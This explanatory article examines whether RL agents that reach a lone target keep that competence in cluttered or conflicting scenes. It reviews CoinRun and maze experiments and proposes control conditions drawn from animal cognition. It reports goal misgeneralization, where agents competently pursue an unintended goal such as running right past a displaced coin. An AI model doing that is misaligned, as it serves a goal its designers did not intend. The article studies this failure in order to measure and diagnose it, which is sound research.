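# Whether competence shown with a single object carries over to cluttered or conflicting choices

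## What a test with one object shows and what it leaves open

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. A distribution shift occurs when the situations in which people run the policy differ systematically from those in which it was trained.

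Under a distribution shift, a policy may stop doing anything useful, which is a failure of capability, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. To claim the second kind of failure, one has to show that the ability survived. An obvious check is to give the agent the intended object (the target) with nothing else around. Suppose the agent gets the target in that test but goes for another object when both are present. Inferring that it prefers the other object, though natural, assumes that competence with a single object carries over to a scene with several.

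### CoinRun

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. Only the coin gives reward, and the level ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

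Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still got past obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had required the same behaviour and so earned the same reward, and the agents seem to have learned to go right. The researchers also made the end wall permeable to test whether the agents were heading for the wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

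When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of this game's training levels, agents missed it far less often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. The share needed differs between tasks, though. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar tasks in small grid mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute required different behaviour. With standard training, about 1% was enough when the goal was a piece of cheese and the substitute was the dish it lay on. Agents needed about 10% when the substitute was a corner of the maze, and about the same share in a task with keys and chests.

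The success of an agent trained partly on randomly placed coins shows that this kind of network can learn to find a coin in the middle of a level. It doesn't show whether a different agent, trained only with the coin in a fixed place, could already find such a coin but passed it by.

### Hits by accident

A character that runs through a level with no regard for the coin will still bump into it now and then, so a raw count of coins collected is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy would touch a coin it could not see. This invisible-object baseline measures contact by pure chance. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would, which suggests that they did not ignore the coin entirely.

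Those agents may have had a weak tendency to move towards the coin, but the method of counting misses could also explain the result. Langosco and colleagues counted a miss only when the character passed the coin and reached the end of the level, so a character that died halfway did not add to the misses. If the trained agents died or got stuck more often than the blind policy, their misses would drop even without such a tendency.

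Two other groups ran comparable checks. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained their own CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and then made the coin invisible to the agent that had trained on fixed coins. It earned nearly the same reward as before, so they put its successes down to chance contact. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that cycled at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. With that many levels the sampling error on the agent's figure is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the gap needs a cause. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava, survives longer and so runs into more coins. They also watched it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with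 the coin in plain view behind it. (Their paper promotes their company's own training method, but these two figures do not depend on it.)

The three measurements give conflicting evidence on whether agents are slightly drawn to the coin. Some of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline, and Armstrong and colleagues note that theirs differs from the one Langosco and colleagues used. Hiding the coin from the same agent is a better baseline than a scripted runner, because it changes only what the agent can see, while a scripted runner also differs from a trained agent in skill. Whether the attraction exists matters because an agent that reliably veers towards a displaced coin must in some way register it, while one that hits it at exactly the chance rate may not register it at all.

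### Two definitions

Whether that last agent counts as a case of goal misgeneralization depends on whose definition one uses.

Langosco and colleagues start from a trajectory, written $\tau$, which is the record of what a policy did in one episode. They compare two explanations of it. Either something with a goal produced it (an "agent" in their technical sense), or a "device" did, meaning a policy that nothing has optimised towards a goal. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so they average over them:

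$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible reward functions, or goals. The weight $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ is the plausibility of a goal before observing the behaviour, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing that goal would produce this trajectory. The right-hand formula does the same for devices $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and if, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, meaning that a goal explains its behaviour better than the absence of one.

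Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One path headed straight for the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave it a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Another path, which wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route, scored 0.07. The calculation therefore clearly distinguishes the two failures in a toy case. They acknowledge that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and for CoinRun they argue from the agents' observed behaviour.

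This definition does not depend on whether the policy could have reached the intended goal. The paper's introduction describes an agent that "might not recognize the coin" when the coin is somewhere else and competently goes to the wrong place, and it calls this goal misgeneralization.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that is missing. They call a model *capable* of a task X in a setting Y if quick tuning would make it do X well in Y, compared with learning X from scratch. (Brief retraining can therefore serve as a test of capability, though they stress that the definition is provisional.) They call its behaviour *consistent with the goal* of doing X in Y if it already does X well there with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

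- the model's capabilities include those necessary for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

If the capability is absent, the failure is called a capability failure. In one clear example, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When its observations were flipped vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

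An agent might run skilfully to the right but be unable to detect a coin anywhere except beside the end wall. Langosco and colleagues' definition counts this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' definition does so only if a little tuning would enable the agent to get the coin. This extra condition may not matter for safety, since a policy that competently pursues a bad outcome does the same damage whether or not it could have detected the good one. But it is hard to justify a claim about preference without the condition. If an agent prefers the rival (a second object or cue that a different learned goal would favour), it must have passed over the target, which it can do only if the target was available to it.

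The clause also defines capability relative to a setting, and mazes with one object and two objects are different settings. An agent's success in reaching a lone target is direct evidence of its capability in the one-object maze. How strong that evidence is for the two-object maze depends on how differently the network processes the two mazes.

### The usual inference

Written out, the argument that people make from a single-object check goes like this:

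1. With only the target present, the agent reaches it.
2. With the target and the rival both present, the agent goes to the rival.
3. So the agent prefers the rival to the target.

The step from 2 to 3 needs an unstated premise, that the ability shown in step 1 survives the change of scene in step 2. Without it, the same observations could also arise because the second object interferes with whatever the agent does to find or single out the first. From here on, "interference" means a loss of performance on one thing caused by the presence of another.

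Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a small maze with nothing else to collect. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs with 100 episodes each, and recorded which object it reached first. They call the resulting frequencies the agent's preferences. They separately count episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, so a total failure is not mistaken for a choice. But a partial failure can be, because an agent that detects the rival object and misses the target may go to the rival just as it would if it preferred it.

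Brown and Young also argue that the behaviour is orderly. They gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held out. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often 89.73% of the time. This is good evidence that the agents weren't choosing haphazardly, but weaker evidence that they had preferences in the everyday sense, because a ranking of objects by how easily the network picks them out among others would be orderly too. The agents' choices did depend more on shape than colour, with crosses the most salient feature and black the least. This doesn't undermine the results, since Brown and Young define preference by how often the agents choose each object, but readers could be misled if they take the word in its everyday sense.

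The evidence of ability in the other studies has a similar limit. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures (the character dies or gets stuck) on levels from the training environment, where the coin typically lies at the end, and counted missed coins on levels where the coin was placed at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite high reward on levels where the two goals agree and success at the *substitute* goal on levels where they diverge. That success comes from the test scene and shows that the agent can still navigate there, but it leaves open whether the agent could have located the cheese if the dish had been somewhere else.

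The test scene itself sometimes provides better evidence. In one task built by Shah and colleagues, an agent gathers apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. They trained it on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, and tested it on long ones, in which it often destroyed all the monsters. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but it collected more apples than an agent seeking only shields would. Apples and shields lay on the same grid, so to the extent that it collected more apples than chance contact would bring, it showed during the test that it could find apples among shields.

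### What success consists of

Success in a scene can be split into three parts, which helps show which part of the missing premise is doubtful. The agent has to *perceive* the target, meaning only that its processing registers that the target is there and where it is. It has to *select* the target, so that this object alone governs what it does next. And it has to *execute*, which in a maze means finding a route and following it.

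A test with a single object measures execution well. It measures perception under the easiest conditions, with no similar shape or colour elsewhere in view. It measures almost nothing about selection, because there is only one object to choose.

Selection depends on capability as well as preference, so capability is not limited to the first and last parts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate which ones are worth pursuing. It makes the point that evaluating a target takes capability, because the agent has to work out whether it can get there and how. An agent may therefore choose badly because it misjudges what it can reach, even if nothing is wrong with its goals.

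CoinRun's training levels are even less informative than a test with a lone target. The coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent can collect every coin without perceiving one. A single-object test can provide evidence of perception only if the target lies somewhere the agent would not have gone anyway. This is difficult to arrange when the competing goal is a place, because the right-hand side of a level can't be removed. It is easier when the competing goal is a separate object, as in a maze where Langosco and colleagues had an agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

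### Three conditions

The remedy is to add a scene with the target and distractors, which are objects that are neither the target nor a rival. This scene comes between the one with the target alone and the one with the target and a rival.

| Condition | What is in the scene | What the agent needs in order to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Target-alone | the target | execution, and perception with nothing to confuse it |
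| Neutral-clutter | the target and distractors | the same, plus picking the target out from other objects |
| Conflict | the target and a rival, where pursuing one costs the other | all of this, plus going for the target over the rival |

The neutral-clutter condition works as a positive control, a condition in which one expects success if the agent has the ability in question. Here the ability is that of reaching the target in company. Two subtractions follow from the three success rates:

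$$\text{clutter cost} = \text{success}_{\text{target-alone}} - \text{success}_{\text{neutral-clutter}}$$

$$\text{rival cost} = \text{success}_{\text{neutral-clutter}} - \text{success}_{\text{conflict}}$$

The drop from adding neutral clutter and the further drop from facing a rival add up to the whole drop from the target-alone condition to the conflict condition. For example, two hypothetical agents might both reach a lone target 95% of the time and both reach it 20% of the time against a rival. If the first reaches it 90% of the time in neutral clutter, it loses 5 points to clutter and 70 to the rival, so something about the rival in particular draws it away. If the second reaches it only 30% of the time in neutral clutter, it loses 65 points before any rival appears, and a preference can explain at most the remaining 10. A tester who ran only the target-alone and conflict conditions would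 see the same 75-point drop in both agents and would probably describe both as preferring the rival.

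## The maze experiment on colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues gave agents in a maze a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the original code, found a flaw in the images and then trained more than 1,000 agents in a cleaner version of the maze.

In the original experiment, the agent trained in randomly generated mazes of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares, each with a yellow line at a random spot. It received an image of the maze and moved up, down, left or right. The episode ended when the agent reached the line, which earned a reward of 10, or after 500 steps. Because the line could be anywhere, always heading for one corner would not have earned much.

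Langosco and colleagues then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem at random spots. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise nearly always went for the gem. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it could not reach one object without passing over the other.

If the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, the red line is the target, the yellow gem is the rival and this is a conflict condition. In training, the agent succeeded with a lone *yellow* line, which differs from the red one in colour, the feature being tested. The usual inference therefore lacks its first step, evidence that the agent can find a red line with nothing else in the maze, because Langosco and colleagues report no such test.

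The original claim was fairly modest. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work that used different objects, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained the agent on a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always took the star. They called this undesirable if one had wanted a gem collector, and argued that when training is consistent with two goals, the agent's inductive biases determine which one it follows. (Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training method to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the data.) This claim about how behaviour generalises holds whether or not the agent could have found the red gem. The stronger claim, that the agent valued colour over shape, requires that it could have found either object.

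### Objects that vanished from the image

The line or the gem was often missing from the image the agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64, which leaves each square of a 25-by-25 maze two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked at 100 randomly chosen levels and found that shrinking had completely erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about 20%. Objects that survived were only one to four coloured pixels in size. For this reason, they describe the evidence for a preference as "relatively weak".

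One can estimate this weakness by supposing that, after shrinking, the line is visible in 50% of levels and the gem in 80%, independently of each other. Suppose also that an agent that sees only one object goes to it, and that an agent that sees neither is equally likely to run into either. The table gives the chance of taking the gem for three hypothetical agents: one with no preference, one that always prefers the gem, and one that does not register red lines even when they are in the image.

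| Objects that survive in the image | Share of levels | No preference | Always prefers the gem | Does not register red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All levels** | 100% | **65%** | **85%** | **90%** |

The first two agents are special cases of a simple formula. If $q$ is the probability that an agent takes the gem when it can see both objects, then

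$$P(\text{gem}) = 0.4q + 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.4q.$$

Setting $q$ to 0.5 gives 65%, and setting it to 1 gives 85%. An agent that always preferred the *line* would still take the gem 45% of the time.

The agent took the gem in 91 of 102 trials (89%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 94% by Wilson's method. The rate expected from an agent that always prefers the gem falls within this interval. Hidden lines would raise the rate for an agent with no preference from 50% to 65%, which is still far below the interval, and such an agent would take 91 or more gems in fewer than one in a million such experiments. The flaw therefore weakens the result, but the remaining 24 percentage points need another cause.

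This conclusion depends little on the assumptions. The 65% figure does not depend on the gem and the line being visible independently of each other, since an indifferent agent's share depends only on how much more often the gem is visible than the line. The 85% figure does assume independence, and could lie anywhere from 80% to 90% depending on whether the two objects tended to be hidden in the same levels or in different ones. The visibility rates are also uncertain, because they come from only 100 levels. But even if the line were visible in 40% of levels and the gem in 88%, an indifferent agent would take the gem 74% of the time, which is still below the interval.

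The last column raises more doubt about whether the agent has a preference. An agent that could never detect a red line would take the gem about 90% of the time, which fits the observed 89% at least as well as a preference for the gem does. More trials of the same kind might not distinguish the two explanations. If the levels that hid the gem always hid the line too, an agent that can't detect red lines and one that prefers gems would both take the gem exactly 90% of the time. Showing a red line on its own would distinguish them, because an agent that can detect red lines should go straight to one whenever it remains visible in the image.

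Such a test would have to record how long the agent took. The yellow line had presumably vanished from many of the training images as well, so the agent had an incentive to learn how to find a goal it could not see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a rule such as following the left-hand wall. An agent with a good search routine will eventually step on a lone red line whether or not it detects the line, and a tester who counted only successes would wrongly credit the agent with detecting it.

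The 2021 version offers some independent support for a colour effect, because the object in the wrong colour was a gem, and gems survived the shrinking much better than lines did. If that gem looked like the later one, the thinness of the line can't fully explain why the agents chose yellow. Koch and colleagues gave no count for that test, so we can't do the same calculation for it.

### A cleaner maze

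Ramanauskas and Şimşek then redesigned the maze to remove the differences in visibility. They fixed it at 5 by 5 squares and cut the empty border, so that both shapes stayed visible after shrinking. They redrew the objects in pure colours, because the old yellow gem and yellow line had been slightly different shades and the old red line had contained a few yellow pixels. They also removed dead ends from the layout. In the original, an object in a corridor could block the only way to the other, so Langosco and colleagues had to discard some trials. In the test mazes, reaching either object ended the episode.

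The first agent they trained to reach a yellow line in this maze also preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The original finding therefore still held after the repair, at least outwardly.

A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from about 40 hours in the original, so the researchers could repeat it many times. In each main experiment they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They then ran every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels and recorded which object it reached first and how many steps it took on average. A trained agent typically needed 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

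The experiment measures capability by the number of steps an agent takes to reach an object. This is more useful than a success rate because even a random agent usually bumps into an object before time runs out. But in a test with two objects, the count stops when the agent reaches either one. An agent that goes straight to gems and can't find red lines will average about 4 steps in a maze with both, so it will count as fully capable. The measure therefore shows that the agent can still navigate the maze, but not that it could have reached the other object.

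As a baseline, Ramanauskas and Şimşek also placed a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line about 20% of the time, because a maze of 25 squares offers few ways around it. They therefore treat a rate of 80% for one object as a full preference for it. This correction is sensible, because without it an agent that always headed for the same object would seem to choose the other one about a fifth of the time.

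However, the correction can't distinguish a full preference from a failure to perceive, because it is based on an agent that could not see the second object. An agent that sees the red line but doesn't care about it will score about 80% for the gem, and so will an agent that can't see it. Only a score well above 80% shows that the agent registers the second object in some way, because it has to steer round the object to step on it less often than chance. This happened in one experiment, where agents trained on a red line against a black background took the red line over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they may have treated the other lines as walls.

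### Which colour channel the agent uses

The agents' apparent preference for yellow depended on the colour of the line. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and a few had no preference but still navigated just as well. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred it to the gem. When it was blue, some agents became less able to reach either object quickly.

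Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the image is encoded. The network receives three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue one. During training, an agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same reward. An agent that came to rely on the green grid will later respond to a green line, but one that came to rely on the red grid will not.

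The mazes in these first tests had textured backgrounds whose colours were spread unevenly over the three grids, which could make some lines easier to spot than others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines against the gem now looked much more alike. When they put a red line against a green one, roughly equal numbers of agents favoured each, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured green over red lines also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, with one preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the other ($R^2 = 0.56$).

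On a black background, a red line does not show up in the green grid. In a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that relies on green alone therefore detects only the gem and goes to it. An observer who sees both objects on the screen records this as a choice of colour over shape. Because the red line is in the input but does not affect the agent's behaviour, this is a failure to perceive the target in the sense of the previous section. The redesign removed the accidental blindness caused by shrinking the image, but not this more systematic kind.

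Ramanauskas and Şimşek still call the behaviour goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, the label applies only if a little tuning would get the agent to respond to red lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't report testing this. The network receives the red grid as input, so the tuning might well be quick.

Channel use doesn't explain everything ($R^2 = 0.56$). One agent in this group, Agent-8894 (named for its random seed), preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Relying on green would explain the first preference but not the second, because the yellow gem has as much green as the green line and the red line has none. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that this agent had learned something about shape.

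In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents, this time on a red line against black. Only one grid then contains the goal, so they expected no ambiguity of colour. They then offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects appear at full strength in the red grid, so an agent using that grid should be able to detect either. The agents split roughly evenly between the line and the gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain. This result is still better evidence of a real choice than the original test was, because neither object was missing from the grid that the agents had needed in training.

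### What changes with the random seed

The 100-agent experiments also show that a result from a single agent may describe that agent and not the procedure that trained it. With the same code, the same pool of levels and the same reward, some agents learned to prefer a green line to a yellow gem and others learned to prefer the gem. Koch and colleagues had attributed the outcome to the agent's inductive biases. Those must matter, but agents with the same architecture and training method share most of them, and these agents still developed different preferences. In the original maze, however, the preference for the yellow gem over the red line appeared in several training runs with different seeds.

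In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, shape guided the agents' choices more than colour. This does not straightforwardly contradict the original result, because their agents used a different network and could make out shapes far more easily. Each square of their maze was 16 by 16 pixels in the image the agent received, whereas a whole object in the original maze might be a single pixel. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the kind of network they used, and cite earlier work on image classifiers that found the same bias.

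They also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many similar training histories in their set serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is reasonable for an average over all the agents, but less so for any individual agent's ranking of objects, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents diverged so much when only the seed changed. Neither study supports a general rule that agents of this kind choose by colour or by shape.

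### One line, and none

Two further controls were easy to run because the backgrounds were plain black, which made black objects invisible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could test their agents on what was in effect a lone yellow line by pairing it with a black gem, and in a maze that looked empty by making both objects black.

The agent is meant to reach yellow lines, so the test with a lone yellow line is a target-alone condition that essentially repeats the training task. It provides no evidence about red lines. The same method could have been used to test a red line, since a red line beside a black gem looks like a red line alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe the single-object test only for the yellow line, so the red line was not tested alone in the re-examination either.

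In the maze with no visible object, some agents surprisingly took only 38 steps on average to hit one of the two invisible objects, against 96 for random movement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek leave open what method these agents were using. They may have been covering the maze more systematically, for example by avoiding squares they had just left. In the other tests, then, an agent that reaches a red line in 38 steps is doing much better than random but might not be responding to the line at all. Its time should be compared with its own time in an apparently empty maze.

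### Agents that failed only with certain pairs

All of this concerns whether an agent could perceive a single object of the wrong colour. A more specific worry is that an agent can handle an object alone but fail when there is a second one. Testing this requires a case in which the objects themselves are not the problem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one almost in passing.

After noticing odd agents at the edges of their plots, the researchers looked for more by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again varying only the seed. White has the full value in the red, green and blue grids, which gives an agent more ways to learn the same task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched for outliers by sorting the results and using statistical tools.

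Agent-9510 lost a large part of its ability when the maze contained two white lines. Both were the object it had trained to reach, so they did not differ in colour or shape, and a preference for one could not have hurt it because touching either would have ended the episode in success. A second line should even have made the task easier, since the nearer of two objects is on average closer than a single one. The loss must therefore come from interference caused by the second line's presence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't give the agent's time with one white line, but that was its training task, and they describe the loss as occurring when two are present.

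This case shows directly that competence did not carry over, whereas the choice of a gem over a red line could have had several causes. A goal can't have caused the failure here unless the agent had somehow acquired an aversion to pairs of lines. If the second object had been a yellow gem and Agent-9510 had drifted to it for the same underlying reason, a tester would probably have recorded a preference.

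Agent-1278, which had a very strong preference for blue lines, could reach a white line in training but failed in a maze with a red line and a green one. Its competence did not carry over either, but the cause is less certain. It may have learned to find white lines through the blue grid, which would show neither the red line nor the green one, so it might have failed just as badly with either line alone. Agent-410 complicates this explanation, because it preferred blue just as strongly and coped with the red and green pair. Testing Agent-1278 on a red line alone and a green line alone would show whether it failed because of the colours or because the two lines appeared together.

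Other agents on the list seem more affected by colour. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement whenever both lines had a single-channel colour (red, green or blue). Agent-9986 was also much less capable with such colours, though it showed no preference among them. Agent-2505, by contrast, had no colour preference and navigated well with every pair.

Failures as clear as Agent-9510's were rare. It was the only one of 512 agents (about 0.2%) that Ramanauskas and Şimşek singled out for breaking down with two white lines, though with a single case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere up to about 1%. Milder interference may have been more common, because they were listing extreme cases, not counting every agent that slowed down a little. The test was also about as easy as one with two objects can be, with a tiny maze, no dead ends, a black background and two copies of a familiar goal. The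 figure is some reassurance that a capable agent will usually stay capable when a second object appears in a maze like this one, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate in a scene with ten objects, or with two that are hard to tell apart.

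## Choosing the conditions between one object and a conflict

Adding a rival object to a maze with a target can draw the agent away from the target, but it also reduces the free floor, may introduce a shape the agent has never seen, and gives the episode a second way to end. Any of these could lower the agent's success, so a tester needs intermediate conditions that introduce these changes one at a time. Comparative psychologists, who study how cognition differs between species, have long designed experiments this way.

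### Controls in animal cognition

An animal that fails to find hidden food may lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Or it may have forgotten where the food went, or be unable to reach it. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same ambiguity in artificial agents, using tasks from Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena where researchers can test software agents with animal experiments.

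One group of tasks adapts a test for primates in which an experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups. In 359 versions, the agent sees a reward drop behind a screen and must climb the right ramp to get it, and it cannot go back if it chooses wrong. In another 239 versions, the reward stays visible because the objects in front of it are transparent or there is no screen. An agent that also fails these versions probably has trouble with ramps, lava or navigation, so its failure with hidden rewards is weak evidence that it lacks object permanence. Like the neutral-clutter condition, the visible versions remove only the difficulty being tested.

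Burden and colleagues also include 521 tasks that test only basic skills such as approaching a reward, because researchers can often safely assume that a chick or a primate values food and can search for it, but can't assume this of an artificial agent. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes the first Animal-AI test battery, which has a category of simple food retrieval for the same reason. The battery later grew into a testbed of 900 tasks (10 levels of 30 tasks, each in three variants), according to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024).

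With animals, experimenters can sometimes supply the motive. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), chicks first imprinted on a virtual object, which made them try to rejoin it whenever they were separated. The experimenters then hid the object behind a screen for two minutes and measured whether the chicks spent more time near that screen. Because imprinting had given the chicks a reason to look for the object, a failure to search would have been easier to interpret.

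Good controls separate only the explanations that the tester thought of. Burden and colleagues checked their method by splitting into two teams. One simulated 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer these from the agents' scores. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at spotting agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness. It missed the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to wherever the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in the cup tasks, because the team's statistical model had no variable for task type.

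### Seven conditions in order

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, recommends that researchers replicate an established animal experiment and then build new designs from it. When an agent is suspected of having learned the wrong goal, the natural experiment to replicate is the conflict test that raised the suspicion, and the other conditions are variations on it. Suppose the target is a red line and the rival is a yellow gem, as in the maze experiment.

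1. *Target alone.* The red line is the only object. If the agent reaches it much faster than it would hit an invisible object, it can detect and reach the target when nothing interferes.
2. *Rival alone.* The yellow gem is the only object. If the agent doesn't go to it, a goal that favours yellow gems is an unlikely explanation for anything else it does. If it does go, that proves little, because some agents may approach any lone object. A lone distractor provides the comparison.
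3. *Target with inert distractors.* An object that the agent has no reason to pursue stands where the rival would be. It has the same size and contrast as the rival, and the total number of objects is the same as in the conflict. Success here rules out the mere presence of another object as the cause of failure.
4. *Target with a lookalike of the rival.* The lookalike has the rival's shape but lacks the feature that the suspected goal favours, so here it could be a grey gem. If the agent still takes the red line, the gem's shape isn't what stops it. If it fails, either the shape confuses it or its goal covers gems of any colour. Showing the grey gem alone helps to decide, because an agent that wants gems should approach it more often than it approaches a lone distractor.
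5. *Full conflict.* The red line and the yellow gem are both present, at equal distances on average. This condition rules out nothing by itself and supplies the behaviour that needs explaining.
6. *Conflict with distances varied.* The tester moves each object closer or further away to find out whether the agent's choice depends on where the target is, where the rival is, or both.
7. *Conflict that continues.* Taking the first object removes it without ending the episode, so the tester can see whether the agent then goes to the other.

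In every condition with two objects, each should appear equally often on the left and on the right. Burden and colleagues estimated that Thursday, an entrant in an Animal-AI competition, navigated better than another entrant, MadStorks, yet the two had similar success rates (30% and 28%). They attribute the similar rates to Thursday's tendency to move right even when the reward was on the left. The estimates for both agents are uncertain, but such a tendency would look like a preference for the rival object if that object was usually on the right.

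#### Varying the distance

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a useful template for the sixth condition. They kept the walls and starting square of one maze fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and made a map by colouring each square according to how well the agent did with the cheese there. Some agents had "blind spots", positions where they did badly although they coped with the cheese elsewhere. The competing goal in that study was a corner of the maze, but with a movable rival one could draw the map twice, with and without the rival. Poor performance at squares that are bad on both maps can't be evidence that the agent prefers the rival.

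It is tempting to measure the strength of a preference by how far out of its way an agent will go. But this also depends on how much training made the agent hurry. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Suppose that an ideal agent values the rival at $V_r$ and the target at $V_t$, that they are $d_r$ and $d_t$ steps away, and that taking either ends the episode. It goes to the rival if $\gamma^{d_r}V_r > \gamma^{d_t}V_t$, which means

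$$d_r - d_t < \frac{\ln(V_r/V_t)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$. With that discount, an ideal agent that valued the rival only 5% more than the target would walk up to 48 extra steps to reach it, which is longer than most detours in their 13-by-13 mazes. Brown and Young gave a reward of 1 for the goal and subtracted 0.1 for every step. If we ignore discounting, a rival worth 1.05 would not justify even one extra step. The same slight preference would therefore look absolute in the first setting but disappear in the second whenever the rival was farther away than the target. Real agents follow learned habits and don't calculate this trade-off, but one should still compare distance curves only between agents trained with the same penalty for delay.

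#### Letting the episode continue

If an agent takes the rival and then goes straight to the target, the target was reachable in that maze and the agent could respond to it from where it stood. This doesn't show that the agent registered the target while the rival was still there, because removing the rival also removes any interference from it. A variant would leave a matched distractor in the rival's place, so that an agent going to the target would do so with another object in view.

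The test isn't possible when reaching either object ends the episode, as in the mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tasks, the episode continued after the mouse reached the corner and ended only when it got the cheese or after 128 steps. Agents with little training on displaced cheese often reached the corner but received little reward for cheese, so in many episodes they evidently didn't go on to collect it. They may not have been pursuing cheese, or may have failed to detect it away from the corner.

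Shah and colleagues give a similar example with a language model. They prompted the model with ten examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then did the sum. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but with none it still asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and when the user replied "6" it answered 8. Continuing the exchange past the needless question showed that the model could do the arithmetic. The sums with one and three unknowns served as controls because they showed that the model could handle numbers of unknowns not included in its examples.

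If every training episode ended when the agent took the first object, the agent has never had to act after taking one, so an episode that continues past that point can itself be unfamiliar. A failure to go on is therefore weaker evidence than a success.

### Finding distractors that are inert

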